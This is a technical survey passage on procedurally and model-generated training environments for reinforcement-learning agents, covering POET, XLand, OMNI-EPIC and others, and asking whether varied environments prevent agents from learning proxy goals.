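The last row of the table uses a prompt, which brings back the original difficulty, because someone who asks for white cheese has already thought of colour and could equally have added a parameter to a simulator. But prompts have the advantage that they can name a whole class of changes. A designer might ask for "objects in unusual colours and materials" without suspecting any particular object. This would catch some features the designer would never have listed, though the designer still has to name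 roughly the right kind of change.

A prompt doesn't always produce the scene it describes. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of training scenes for robots. Scans of real buildings look realistic but are hard to alter, procedural generators are easy to control but look less real, and prompted systems such as Genie look realistic but don't allow precise changes. The paper's own prototype uses a procedural simulator, in which a language model rearranges a simulated home to make it harder to navigate. The language model can shift and rotate objects on a list of movable furniture, which gives it exact control over their placement, but it can't change how they look.

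Genie 4 may also tend to drift back toward ordinary scenes. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini will "contextually adapt your prompt to match the surrounding scene" and will steer the world between inputs to keep it coherent. This is useful for a film-maker, but it could be a nuisance for someone trying to break a correlation, because training sometimes needs an object that doesn't fit the scene. It would be easy to test how far Gemini alters strange requests by asking for white cheese a thousand times and counting how often the cheese is white.

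### Mistakes that give the answer away

Learned models also make mistakes, and an agent can learn to use a regular mistake as a cue. In Genie 3, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, clear text often appears only when the prompt contains it. Suppose a robot is trained there to find a bakery on a street of shops, and the prompt mentions only the bakery. If only the bakery's sign is readable, the robot can succeed by going to the readable sign. This habit would be useless on a real street, where every sign is readable. The correlation comes from the way the generator works, and was neither designed by anyone nor present in the data.

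*Google Genie 4 Turns Text Into Interactive Worlds*, in The Hans India, lists faults in the newer model that could have the same effect. Details drift in longer sessions, objects change or disappear, and sound may not match the picture. If objects named in the prompt turned out to be more stable than the rest, an agent might learn to seek whatever stays the same. This is speculation, but a designer would be unlikely to list this kind of stability as something to vary, because real objects don't differ in this way.

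Small errors also add up in a learned model, and the worst-case bound given earlier for a simulator that nearly matches the real system still applies. For an agent that acts on every frame for two minutes at 24 frames per second, or 2,880 frames, the bound is informative only if η, the model's error at each step, is below about 0.0007. The bound is therefore unlikely to provide a guarantee for a model whose objects sometimes vanish.

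Zhang and colleagues discuss the worry that agents will overfit to the artifacts of synthetic environments. They answer that programs and learned models can complement each other, with a program holding the rules and checking success while a language model fills in content such as web pages, objects and stories. In the maze, ordinary code would track the cheese and award the point for reaching it, and a learned model would decide what the cheese looks like. The reward would then stay reliable even if the cheese looked odd. But this protects only against errors in what the code controls, and the rules in the code stay fixed.

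Some researchers avoid using learned models to generate environments. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) warns that environments written by language models may contain hallucinations, and instead uses rules to generate fictional worlds. Language-model agents train by searching templated articles about these worlds to answer multi-step questions. The trained agents transferred to real search benchmarks, and on newer ones they often outperformed agents trained on real-world data. One likely reason is that the model had not memorized any of the invented facts, so agents had to look up answers to score well. If so, the very simple generator removed a correlation between remembered facts and correct answers that a realistic one would have preserved.

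## Procedural grammars: new combinations of known parts

*PhantomEnvironments* uses rules to assemble its fictional worlds, and designers of games and simulated homes often do the same with rooms, objects and goals. A set of such rules is called a grammar. Even a short grammar can generate more levels than anyone could list, including many that its author never imagined. A grammar therefore seems a natural reply to the unknown-unknowns objection, though how good a reply it is depends on what the rules recombine.

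### Deriving a level

A formal grammar has four parts:

G = (N, Σ, R, S).

Σ contains the terminal symbols, which are the parts of a finished level. N contains placeholders, R contains the production rules for replacing them, and S is the placeholder that every level starts from. A derivation applies one rule at a time until no placeholders remain. The following grammar builds a row of rooms for a mouse that starts on the left. Its placeholders begin with capital letters.

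- Level → Room, or Room Door Level
- Room → Object
- Door → open door, or locked door
- Object → key, or cheese

| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | Level |
| Level becomes Room Door Level | Room, Door, Level |
| Level becomes Room | Room, Door, Room |
| Each Room becomes Object | Object, Door, Object |
| First Object becomes key | key, Door, Object |
| Door becomes locked door | key, locked door, Object |
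| Last Object becomes cheese | key, locked door, cheese |

A drawing program then turns the last line into a room with a key, a locked door, and a second room with cheese.

A Level can contain another Level, so the row can be any length. Each room has two possible objects and each door has two possible states, which gives 8 levels with two rooms and 524,288 with ten. The number of rooms has no limit, so Θ, the set of all levels the rules can derive, is infinite. But every level is a sequence of the same four terminal symbols, and none contains a trapdoor.

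### Millions of goals, thirty objects

Suppose a larger grammar has 30 objects (six kinds in five colours) and four relations, such as "near" and "on top of". A simple goal applies one relation to two objects in a particular order, and the two may be of the same kind and colour, so there are 4 × 30 × 30 = 3,600 simple goals. If a task combines two different simple goals, there are 3,600 × 3,599 / 2 = 6,478,200 possible tasks.

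All of these tasks use the same 30 objects and four relations. No derivation produces a striped ball, and none requires one object to be heavier than another unless "heavier than" is one of the four relations.

If the designer added a pattern, plain or striped, there would be 60 objects and 14,400 simple goals, four times as many goals as before. Going from one goal per task to two had a much larger effect, multiplying the number of tasks by about 1,800, into the millions. But of the two changes, only adding the pattern can expose an agent that relies on objects being plain. So the size of a task space is a poor guide to how many features it keeps fixed.

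### Correlations inside a symbol

A grammar can break a correlation between two of its symbols by deriving one without the other. In the row of rooms, a mouse has little reason to associate cheese with locked doors, because cheese also appears behind open ones. But a correlation inside a single symbol remains in every derivation. If the drawing program always paints cheese yellow, cheese will be yellow in every room the grammar generates.

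The designer can fix this by splitting the symbol into one for colour and one for shape, so that the grammar can derive white cheese as easily as yellow cheese. However, the designer has to know which symbol to split and which properties to separate. It is especially easy to leave an object's look and its function in one symbol. A "key" usually both looks like a key and opens doors, so an agent that looks for the shape does as well as one that looks for whatever opens the door.

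ProcTHOR generates simulated homes for training robots. Yeo and colleagues describe such a home as a graph of objects, their attributes (such as position, rotation, scale and material), and relations such as "on" and "inside". In one of their examples, a robot finds the fridge in its training home but can't find it after the furniture has moved. Generating more layouts is a sensible remedy for that failure. But procedural generators like ProcTHOR typically sample objects from a database. If every fridge in the database looks like a white or steel box, no layout will contain one behind a wooden cupboard door.

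### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) shows how much variety a small vocabulary can provide. XLand, its three-dimensional world, has objects in three colours and four shapes. Goals use four relations (near, on, see and hold) and their negations, applied to objects, players and floors, which gives about 200 basic statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal joins statements with "and" and "or", and the agent earns a reward at every step when its goal is true. With up to three alternatives of three statements each, there are more than 10^18 goals and 10^37 two-player games. The landscape consists of tiles, and a 9 by 9 grid has more than 10^16 layouts.

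The agent receives its goal in coded form, and the goal changes from game to game, so a habit of fetching purple spheres would fail in most games. One strength of grammars is that random recombination will keep separating the true goal from a proxy when both have symbols, even if nobody suspects that proxy.

The researchers tested the agent on 11,746 held-out tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven other players. It earned some reward in 95% of them. A person could not have solved the tasks it failed either, including one with a physics bug. Earning some reward is a weak test, but the agent also did well on 42 hand-made tasks such as capture the flag, where it averaged 585 out of 900.

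XLand also shows how a grammar can fix a feature that its vocabulary would allow to vary. The generator follows rules about which tiles may touch, so that ramps connect the floors and players can reach most places. As a result, no training world had a region that a player could not escape. The researchers then created tasks in which a chasm separated the agent from an object it had to reach. The agent needed to build a ramp across, but it fell in and stayed there. Stooke and colleagues suggest that agents assume they cannot get trapped.

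A chasm could presumably be built from the existing tiles, in an arrangement that the generator ruled out. Designers have good reason to rule out levels that trap players or have no solution, but every such constraint gives all the levels a feature in common. In the row of rooms, a designer might ban cheese behind a locked door when there is no key, and a mouse trained there would then never learn that some doors are not worth waiting at.

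The agent handled some changes of this kind. Another hand-made task had an upper floor but no ramp, a layout the training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. This describes one recorded episode, and the researchers acknowledge that throwing objects may be the agent's fallback behavior. The agent failed the tasks that needed several ramps.

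The evidence is stronger for another fixed feature, which is that goals never changed during a training episode. When the researchers changed goals mid-episode in 500 tasks, the agent did almost as well as it did when they also reset its memory at the change. These results count against the strong form of the objection, though the agent was told its new goal in the goal-change test.

### Rules that change what objects do

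Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand so that an object's function could vary as well. They also use the term "production rules", but their rules act during play, not while a program builds the level. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. In another game, the same two objects may have no effect on each other or may produce a dead end. The game can hide some or all of its rules from the agent. The enlarged space has more than 10^40 tasks.

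Here the agent can no longer tell what a black cube does by looking at it, so it has to experiment. The agent, AdA, gets several 10-to-40-second attempts at each task and adapts through memory alone, like the policy for the Rubik's cube hand. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

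Bauer and colleagues also compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on 25 billion. The larger pool gave better scores on held-out tasks, especially the hardest ones, and the benefit was greater for a larger network. Both pools and the test tasks came from the same language, so the comparison shows only that scaling helps with new combinations of known parts.

Some situations that the language could express were still too rare for AdA to learn. In the Spacer Tool task, the player has to use one object to move another. Some people solved it and AdA did not, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to how extremely rare such situations are in XLand. They also let AdA watch human demonstrations of some tasks before it tried them. This sometimes worked very well, but it could not overcome the limits of the training distribution.

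Some features of the rule format are fixed. As soon as a rule's condition holds, the objects involved vanish and new ones appear. The format cannot express a reaction that takes a minute or works only half the time, so an agent trained on any number of these rules could come to rely on immediate and certain results.

### Generating the task together with the level

In most of the work on unsupervised environment design described so far, the algorithm varies the level while the task stays the same. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, vary both. They write each task as a reward machine, a small diagram that keeps track of the agent's progress and determines its reward. Formally, it is

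⟨U, P, δ, R, u₀, u_A⟩.

U is a set of stages, starting at u₀ and ending at u_A. P is a set of propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is in front of a ball". The function δ determines the next stage from the current stage and the propositions that are true now. R assigns a reward to each change of stage.

For the task "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the reward machine starts at u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent faces a ball. From there it moves to u_A when the agent faces a red square, and the agent receives a reward of 1. Facing a red square first has no effect, because at u₀ the machine responds only to balls. A reward machine can therefore specify an order, unlike an XLand goal, which depends only on the current state.

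The levels are grids of rooms with balls, squares, keys and doors in six colours, and doors can be open, closed or locked. The vocabulary of 889 propositions follows from these parts. An instruction may leave out an object's colour or a door's state, so there are 21 descriptions of movable objects (3 kinds × 7 colour options) and 28 descriptions of doors (7 colour options × 4 state options).

| Proposition | Number |
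|---|---|
| The agent faces an object | 21 + 28 = 49 |
| The agent carries a movable object | 21 |
| Two movable objects are side by side | 21 × 22 / 2 = 231 |
| A movable object is beside a door | 21 × 28 = 588 |
| Total | 889 |

Tasks in the main experiments have one to five steps, so there are up to 889^5 (about 5.6 × 10^14) five-step tasks alone. Most are impossible in any given level, since a task may require a red door in a grid that has none. When the researchers sampled tasks and levels separately, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable.

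The ATLAS system applies PLR and ACCEL to the pairs. Selecting by regret gradually fills both methods' buffers with solvable pairs. ACCEL can also edit both halves of a pair, for example by moving an object or adding a step to the task. If the agent completes only part of a task, ACCEL can turn that part into an easier task, or the remainder into a new one.

When levels and tasks were sampled separately, agents trained with domain randomization learned to solve almost nothing, while those trained with PLR and ACCEL did far better. The researchers then restricted each task to objects that its level contained, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. With this change, domain randomization solved about 91.6% of a hand-designed test set, matching PLR and ACCEL, which had gained only 1 to 3%. So the main benefit of choosing pairs by regret was avoiding impossible ones. The version of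 ACCEL that started from a single room, a single object and a one-step task ended up about as good as the others, so edits alone were enough to make up for a very simple starting point.

A locked door always needs a key of its own colour. This rule is in the grid world's code rather than in the 889 propositions, so neither task edits nor level edits can produce a blue door that opens with a green key. An agent trained on any of these pairs could learn to match colours without learning to check which key works.

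### Are the test tasks new in the right way?

As with unseen mazes, success on held-out tasks is relevant to the objection only if those tasks contain something the training language could not express.

| Tests | Number of tasks | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, generated | 11,746 | Combinations of worlds and games, and most of the other players |
| Stooke and colleagues, hand-made | 42 | Combinations, including some that the generator made very rarely or not at all |
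| Bauer and colleagues, generated | 1,000 | Combinations |
| Bauer and colleagues, hand-made for one player | 30 | Combinations, a few of them very rare in training |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, hand-made | 150 | Combinations, with six unfamiliar room layouts and some longer or branching tasks |

None of these sets adds a kind of object or a relation. Unfamiliar players in XLand come closest to new symbols, because the agent had not trained with their behaviour. But nobody designed them to break a particular correlation, as the anti-expert did in the earlier experiment with a misleading partner. The tests therefore provide a good deal of evidence about unsampled levels in Θ but very little about unknown unknowns. The most informative cases are the few hand-made levels that broke one of the generator's constraints, and agents had mixed results on those.

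If a test instruction named a colour that the agent had never encountered, a failure might only mean that the agent could not interpret the instruction. A better test would keep the instruction familiar and change the level. For example, researchers could train the agent with only plain objects, then ask for a cube in a level containing a striped cube and a plain sphere. If the agent went to the sphere, that would suggest it had been relying on plainness.

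### Where new symbols come from

People usually define the parts that a procedural grammar combines. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) gives the example of a fire engine that must cross a burning forest. One expert defines the types of tile, such as road, vegetation, water and fire. Another writes a starting level and a set of permitted changes, such as turning a burning tile into road. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, then generates a varied family of levels. Liu and David note that the starting level and the permitted changes together determine the whole search space.

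In Liu and David's example, the forest has 16 tiles, and the expert fixes the positions of the start, the goal and one water tile. If each of the other 13 tiles can be road, vegetation or fire, there are at most 3^13 (about 1.6 million) forests. All of them have the goal in the bottom right corner, so an engine that learned to drive to that corner would succeed in every one, like the mouse whose cheese never moved. This is not a criticism of their results, because they wanted to speed up learning, not to test for wrong goals.

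Automatic methods often work within a vocabulary of this kind. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes XLand-MiniGrid, a two-dimensional version of XLand in which each task combines a goal from a fixed list with rules that turn one tile into another. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to write reward machines, and tests the method in XLand-MiniGrid among other environments. People don't have to write each machine themselves, but the environment still supports only the goals and rules on its lists.

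Board game generation has a similar limit. The Ludii language describes games using keywords for boards, pieces and moves, and GAVEL evolves new games by having a language model rewrite parts of existing descriptions. Some of the results may be games that nobody has played before, but Ludii can run only the keywords its programmers have implemented.

A program can also extend a grammar itself, but not every extension enlarges Θ. Suppose the program finds that levels with a key beside a locked door are useful and adds a symbol for that arrangement. The grammar could already derive the arrangement, so Θ stays the same. The arrangement may now come up more often, though, which can help with rare levels like Spacer Tool. Splitting "cheese" into a colour and a shape enlarges Θ only if the drawing program can paint cheese in another colour.

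Otherwise the new symbols have to come from an outside source, such as a database of objects or a language model. A designer who asks a language model for a hundred household objects will probably get some they would not have listed themselves. But each object comes with its usual look and function. If every fire extinguisher on the list is red, the agent has no reason to recognize extinguishers by anything but their colour, whichever rooms the grammar puts them in. A language model that writes new code can go further, because code can also define relations and physical rules that the old grammar could not express.

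## Open-ended search and environments written as code

Grammars, simulators and learned world models all require a designer to fix the space of levels before the agent starts training. Supporters of open-ended search hope to avoid this with a process that keeps inventing new environments and learning to solve them, with no fixed target, much as evolution produced both tall trees and the giraffes that feed on them. Such a search might find a feature that no designer had in mind. What it can find is limited by what it can change, and researchers have moved from searches that adjust a few numbers to searches that write whole programs.

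### Courses and walkers that develop together

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The walker has motors in its hips and knees, and ten rangefinders detect the ground ahead. It earns reward for moving to the right, loses a little for tilting its body or straining its motors, and gets −100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the right-hand end with a score of at least 230.

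POET keeps a population of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls the walker on it. The first pair is flat ground and an untrained network. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

- **Mutation.** If a course's walker scores at least 200, POET can make randomly altered copies of the course. It keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial. The most novel copies get priority, and the oldest courses leave when the population is full.
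- **Practice.** Each network trains on its own course. POET tries 512 random variations of the network's weights and moves the weights towards the variations that scored well.
- **Transfer.** POET regularly tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visiting walker beats the resident, either immediately or after one step of practice, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Wang and colleagues found that transfer was essential for the hardest courses. They took three courses that POET had solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively. These walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

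The courses themselves come from a short list of parameters.

| Obstacle | Initial value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The first three obstacles each have a lower and an upper limit, so eight numbers and a random seed describe a course completely. Mutation can change any of these numbers but cannot add another, so although POET itself selects which courses to visit, its Θ is fixed, as in the mouse example.

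### Landscapes drawn by a network

A year later, the same group tried to remove this limit in *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020). They wanted a course encoding that would allow possibilities "beyond the imagination of its designer". They replaced the eight numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network, a small neural network that takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there. Running the network for every x draws the whole landscape.

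These networks start simple and generate flat or sloping ground. Mutations then change their weights and add nodes and connections. Each node applies a function such as a sine or a square, so the landscapes become more intricate as the networks grow. In theory, the networks can generate any landscape at any level of detail.

The new encoding needed a new measure of novelty because the original POET compared courses by their hand-picked parameters. Wang and colleagues instead compare courses by how the walkers rank on them. POET runs every current and archived walker on a course and clips very low and very high scores, because complete failure and complete mastery give little information about learning. It then replaces the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is its average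 distance from its five nearest courses. On the original obstacles, this measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same diversity and difficulty, but it requires no knowledge of what the obstacles are.

The measure is relevant to the unknown-unknowns objection because it can detect a feature that nobody has named. Suppose a population contains three mice, and each mouse's score, invented for this example, is the share of mazes in which it gets the cheese in time.

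| Mouse | Score with yellow cheese | Scaled rank | Score with white cheese and a yellow decoy | Scaled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese, fast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Seeks cheese, slow | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Seeks yellow things, very fast | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Two mazes with yellow cheese and the same ranking are at distance 0, however different their walls look. The maze with white cheese is at distance √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22, from either of them. POET would treat it as highly novel, even though the calculation does not include colour.

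This works only if the mice differ in what they seek. If all three sought yellow things, all three would fail with white cheese, and POET would discard the maze as too hard. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment gives some reason for optimism, since their agents developed different preferences after identical training. The generator also has to produce a maze with white cheese before the measure can score it.

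To track progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers trained up to that point and that POET eventually solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but in the enhanced version it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Other methods with the same computing budget could solve some courses from early in a run but did much worse on later ones, even when the researchers changed the ground gradually from flat to its final shape.

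The enhanced version generates many landscapes but varies nothing else. The network returns one height for each position, so it cannot produce tunnels, overhangs or low branches. The walker's body and reward never change, and the finish is always at the right-hand end. A walker that heads for the finish and one that just heads right therefore do equally well on every course, as in CoinRun when the coin is always at the far right.

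Wang and colleagues expect obstacle courses to run out of new challenges eventually, "in a way that life on Earth has not". They think the algorithm is arguably unbounded and the domain is the limiting factor, and they call for a domain without bounds, or at least one with bounds beyond human conception.

### A language model as the author

Program code is an obvious candidate for such a domain. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models propose tasks and write the environments for them, including the rewards. The system works through a cycle:

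1. **Archive.** The system stores every task it has attempted, whether or not an agent learned it. Each entry contains a description in words and the environment's code. Three descriptions supplied by the researchers start the archive.
2. **Proposal.** The system picks a task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and shows them to a language model with a note of which ones succeeded. The model proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
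3. **Code.** A language model turns the description into a Python program. The program sets up the world, updates it after each action, calculates the reward and decides when an episode ends. For a bridge with moving segments, it would place the robot at one end, move the segments at each step, reward progress across, and stop if the robot fell.
4. **Repair.** If the program does not run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. After that the system drops the task.
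5. **Interestingness check.** A language model compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new.
6. **Training.** An agent learns the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.
7. **Success detection.** A separate piece of generated code checks whether the agent did what the description asked. If it did not, the model revises the environment, perhaps by making the world simpler or changing the reward, and the agent tries again. After a set number of failures, the task enters the archive as failed.

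Steps 2 and 5 depend on what Faldor and colleagues call a model of interestingness. Earlier attempts to define interestingness by a formula failed because algorithms could score well without producing anything interesting. The researchers instead use a language model as the judge, because it has learned from many human judgements about what is new and worthwhile.

They ran the full cycle five times. In the run they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected one as uninteresting. The archive visibly shaped the proposals. After agents had crossed one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

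A longer run of 200 iterations skipped the training and assumed that agents would solve every task. None of the three starting descriptions contained moving objects, but the system produced levers, buttons, moving obstacles and platforms that moved up and down. This supports the open-ended reply more directly than anything in POET, because the language model supplied kinds of variation that the researchers had not listed.

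### Every environment, in principle

Faldor and colleagues want to reach "Darwin completeness", the ability to generate any possible learning environment. They argue that code can achieve this because Python is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation, given enough time and memory. A system that could write any Python program could therefore create any environment that a computer can simulate.

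Their system writes code for one physics simulator, PyBullet, and they say it is not yet Darwin complete. As a next step, they suggest letting the language model install or modify other simulators, or write new ones, but they say this would need more capable models.

Their experiments also covered less than the language can express. The agent was a simulated R2D2 robot with six actions: wait, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, and jump. The researchers trained a separate specialist for each task. They did not aim to test how well an agent generalizes across tasks, and they present no evidence on it.

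Training a separate specialist for each task means the objection can still apply when the archive is varied. Suppose one task in the archive has yellow cheese and another has white. A specialist trained only on the first can still learn to seek yellow things, and the second task won't correct this. Starting a specialist from an earlier network may carry over some of what that network learned, but a correction is much more likely if one agent trains on both tasks. Faldor and colleagues mention a single policy for all environments as future work.

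Complete freedom would also create a problem for the guarantee behind minimax regret. A space that contains every environment includes two mazes that look identical, each with white cheese and a yellow decoy, but one rewards reaching the cheese and the other rewards reaching the decoy. If reaching either object ends the episode, a mouse that goes to the decoy with probability q has a regret of q in the first maze and 1 − q in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest, at 0.5, when it chooses either object with equal probability. The designer therefore has to exclude the second maze or tell the agent in each level what it should do. A designer who wants an agent to pursue a particular goal needs a space that holds that goal fixed but is large in every other respect.

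### What newer systems let the model change

Two systems from 2026 use code-writing models to train agents that must handle more than one environment, which makes them more relevant than a collection of specialists.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) trains one agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight their way down through dungeon floors. A language model takes an existing level and the agent's recent success rates as input, describes a new level, and writes a program for it. Throughout training, about 20% of the steps come from the ordinary game and the rest from generated levels.

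The programs can arrange blocks, creatures and resources in any combination and give the player equipment at the start. They choose the level's goal from achievements that the game already recognizes. They can change the game's rules only through 12 adjustable quantities, such as how often creatures appear, how much damage they do and how quickly the player gets hungry. A program therefore can't introduce, for example, a new creature behaviour or a new material. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the model configures an existing world and cannot yet invent new mechanics.

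The method worked well within these limits. The researchers trained agents for 2 billion steps and tested them on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 48.55 |
| Complete system, but with the starting level for each new program chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Complete system with a smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
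| Complete system with a still smaller one (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goal of each level | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training on the game | 41.59 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

Some skills appeared only with the full system. Its agents defeated a gnome warrior in about 15% of episodes, while agents trained by the existing methods never did. None of those methods did better than ordinary training, including PLR, which could vary only the random seeds that determine the terrain. Choosing goals alone added little, so most of the benefit came from changing the world. This is good evidence that a more expressive Θ can teach harder skills.

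Other researchers made Craftax, but the agent trains on it throughout, and the test worlds come from the same generator as the ordinary game. The test worlds are levels in the parameter space Θ that training did not sample, so the Craftax result is not evidence about fixed features.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) gives the language model more freedom. Its coding agent builds three-dimensional streets and cities from text or an image in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. The agent can use ready-made operations to place and edit objects, and it can run any Python code that the engine accepts. When a problem keeps recurring, the agent writes a new tool or a set of instructions and saves it for later scenes. On nine test scenes, a coding agent without these aids scored 0.16 for quality. Ready-made operations raised the score to 0.45, repeated checking added 0.10, and saved tools and instructions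 added a further 0.21.

The training environments vary only in some ways, even though the system can run arbitrary code. The buildings and objects come from an existing library, and the only tasks are to reach a given point or find a given type of object. The system checks that walkable ground connects the starting point to each goal. This check is sensible, but as with the landscapes in XLand, it means an agent never has to recognize that it can't reach its goal. Other checks reject floating or colliding objects and use a vision-language model to judge whether the scene matches its description, which might also remove a strange object that would have been useful for training.

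The agents in these worlds are language models that learn by writing down lessons from experience, without changing their weights. In one experiment, the developers fixed the number of practice episodes at 200 and varied the number of environments from 1 to 30. More environments raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model by 5.5 percentage points. This test isolates the effect of variety better than most, because the amount of practice stayed the same.

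In another experiment, the generator made the tasks harder whenever the agent had mastered the current level of difficulty. On a separate navigation benchmark, this agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent trained at a constant difficulty and 50% for an untrained one. But the difficulty levels varied only in path length and obstacle density. Although the system can execute arbitrary engine code, the curriculum behind this result had fewer dimensions than POET's table of obstacles.

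*SimWorld Studio* describes the benchmark as external and concludes that agents learned transferable navigation rather than shortcuts. The benchmark comes from a different paper, so it is a stronger test than new levels from the same generator. However, it shares several authors with the SimWorld library that *SimWorld Studio* builds on. The two sets of scenes may well have objects, visual style and placement conventions in common, and a shortcut that relied on one of these would also pass the test. The agents also observe the distance and direction to their goal, so they have little opportunity to confuse it with something else.

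### Environments for language-model agents

Many current agents work with text, websites and software tools instead of controlling a body with legs or wheels. Their environments don't need convincing graphics or physics, and are easier to write as code because the systems they imitate are already code. For example, an environment might be a mock online shop with a database of orders, a few functions for looking up and refunding purchases, and a program that checks the final state of the database.

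Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They distinguish symbolic synthesis, which writes environments as explicit rules or code, from neural synthesis, which uses learned world models. In their account, symbolic methods first built environments around given tasks, then from real-world material, and then from scratch. Each stage gave the generator more flexibility and covered a wider range of environments.

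Their survey also separates three ways for environments to change as an agent improves. Some systems adjust a neural environment's internal parameters to simulate other states and outcomes. Some make the tasks harder, as *SimWorld Studio*'s curriculum did. Others widen the range of scenarios or add new structures. Tasks can get harder without varying any feature that all earlier environments held fixed, so saying that environments "evolve" with the agent is not enough to answer the objection.

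Li and colleagues list four qualities that a generated environment should have: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. They report that researchers have established ways to check correctness, but that evaluation of the other three "remains under-researched". This is understandable, because an environment that crashes or rewards the wrong answer is immediately useless, while a missing kind of variety causes no visible trouble during training. As a result, developers can produce thousands of working environments without a standard way to tell how much they differ.

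The survey finds that existing environments are poorly suited to settings with several agents. If so, many language-model agents rarely practise with other agents that are mistaken or dishonest. A similar gap in training left the sphere-visiting agent following its anti-expert.

### How varied are the generated tasks?

Faldor and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements. They converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. They reduced each list to two dimensions, laid a grid over the result, and counted the squares that contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more squares than either a version without the archive or one that neither asked for interesting tasks nor checked for them. Each version ran three times.

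*OMNI-EPIC* also modifies *Enhanced POET*'s count of solved environments, so that a task counts only if a language model rates it as interesting compared with earlier ones. By this measure, OMNI-EPIC kept producing new tasks for as long as the budget allowed. But language models both propose the tasks and judge whether they are interesting, so a blind spot in the proposals could easily not show up in the score.

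The generated tasks also fell into clusters. One contained variations on kicking a ball into a goal, and another contained variations on fetching an object. The fetching tasks took place outdoors, in connected rooms or on two floors joined by a ramp, and they differed in the number of objects and the time allowed. Faldor and colleagues reasonably regard these variations as useful for making agents robust, but the clusters also show that a large number of tasks can contain only a few ideas.

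They could not rule out that the system was reproducing environments from the language model's training data, although they searched online and found no matches. This would not matter much for the objection, because an old environment that contains the missing feature is more useful than an original one without it.

A more serious difficulty is that varied text does not guarantee the variety needed to correct a wrong goal. A maze in a castle and a maze in a submarine have very different descriptions, but if both contain yellow cheese, neither separates the two goals. Changing one colour value in the castle maze barely alters its description or code, yet it can produce the only level that separates them. A grid of text embeddings would record the submarine as the greater innovation. Under the ranking of agents in *Enhanced POET*, the colour change would count as the greater innovation, provided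 that the agents differed in what they sought.

### Interesting to people

A generator that is literally Darwin-complete defeats the objection. No feature stays fixed across every program that Python can express, so the premise that some feature accompanies success throughout Θ is false. But a real system writes only a few hundred or a few million programs, and its language model determines which ones. The missing feature is now possible but not necessarily likely, so the problem moves from Θ to the training distribution.

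A language model's usual suggestions still cover more than one designer would think of. If asked to vary a delivery task, it may suggest darkness, ice, a locked gate, an aggressive dog or a strike, because people have written about all of these. A robotics engineer thinking about friction might miss several. The moving platforms in OMNI-EPIC are a modest example of this. A language model can also name problems that specialists have already published. For a skin-cancer classifier, it could list rulers in photographs, which the people who built the original classifier overlooked.

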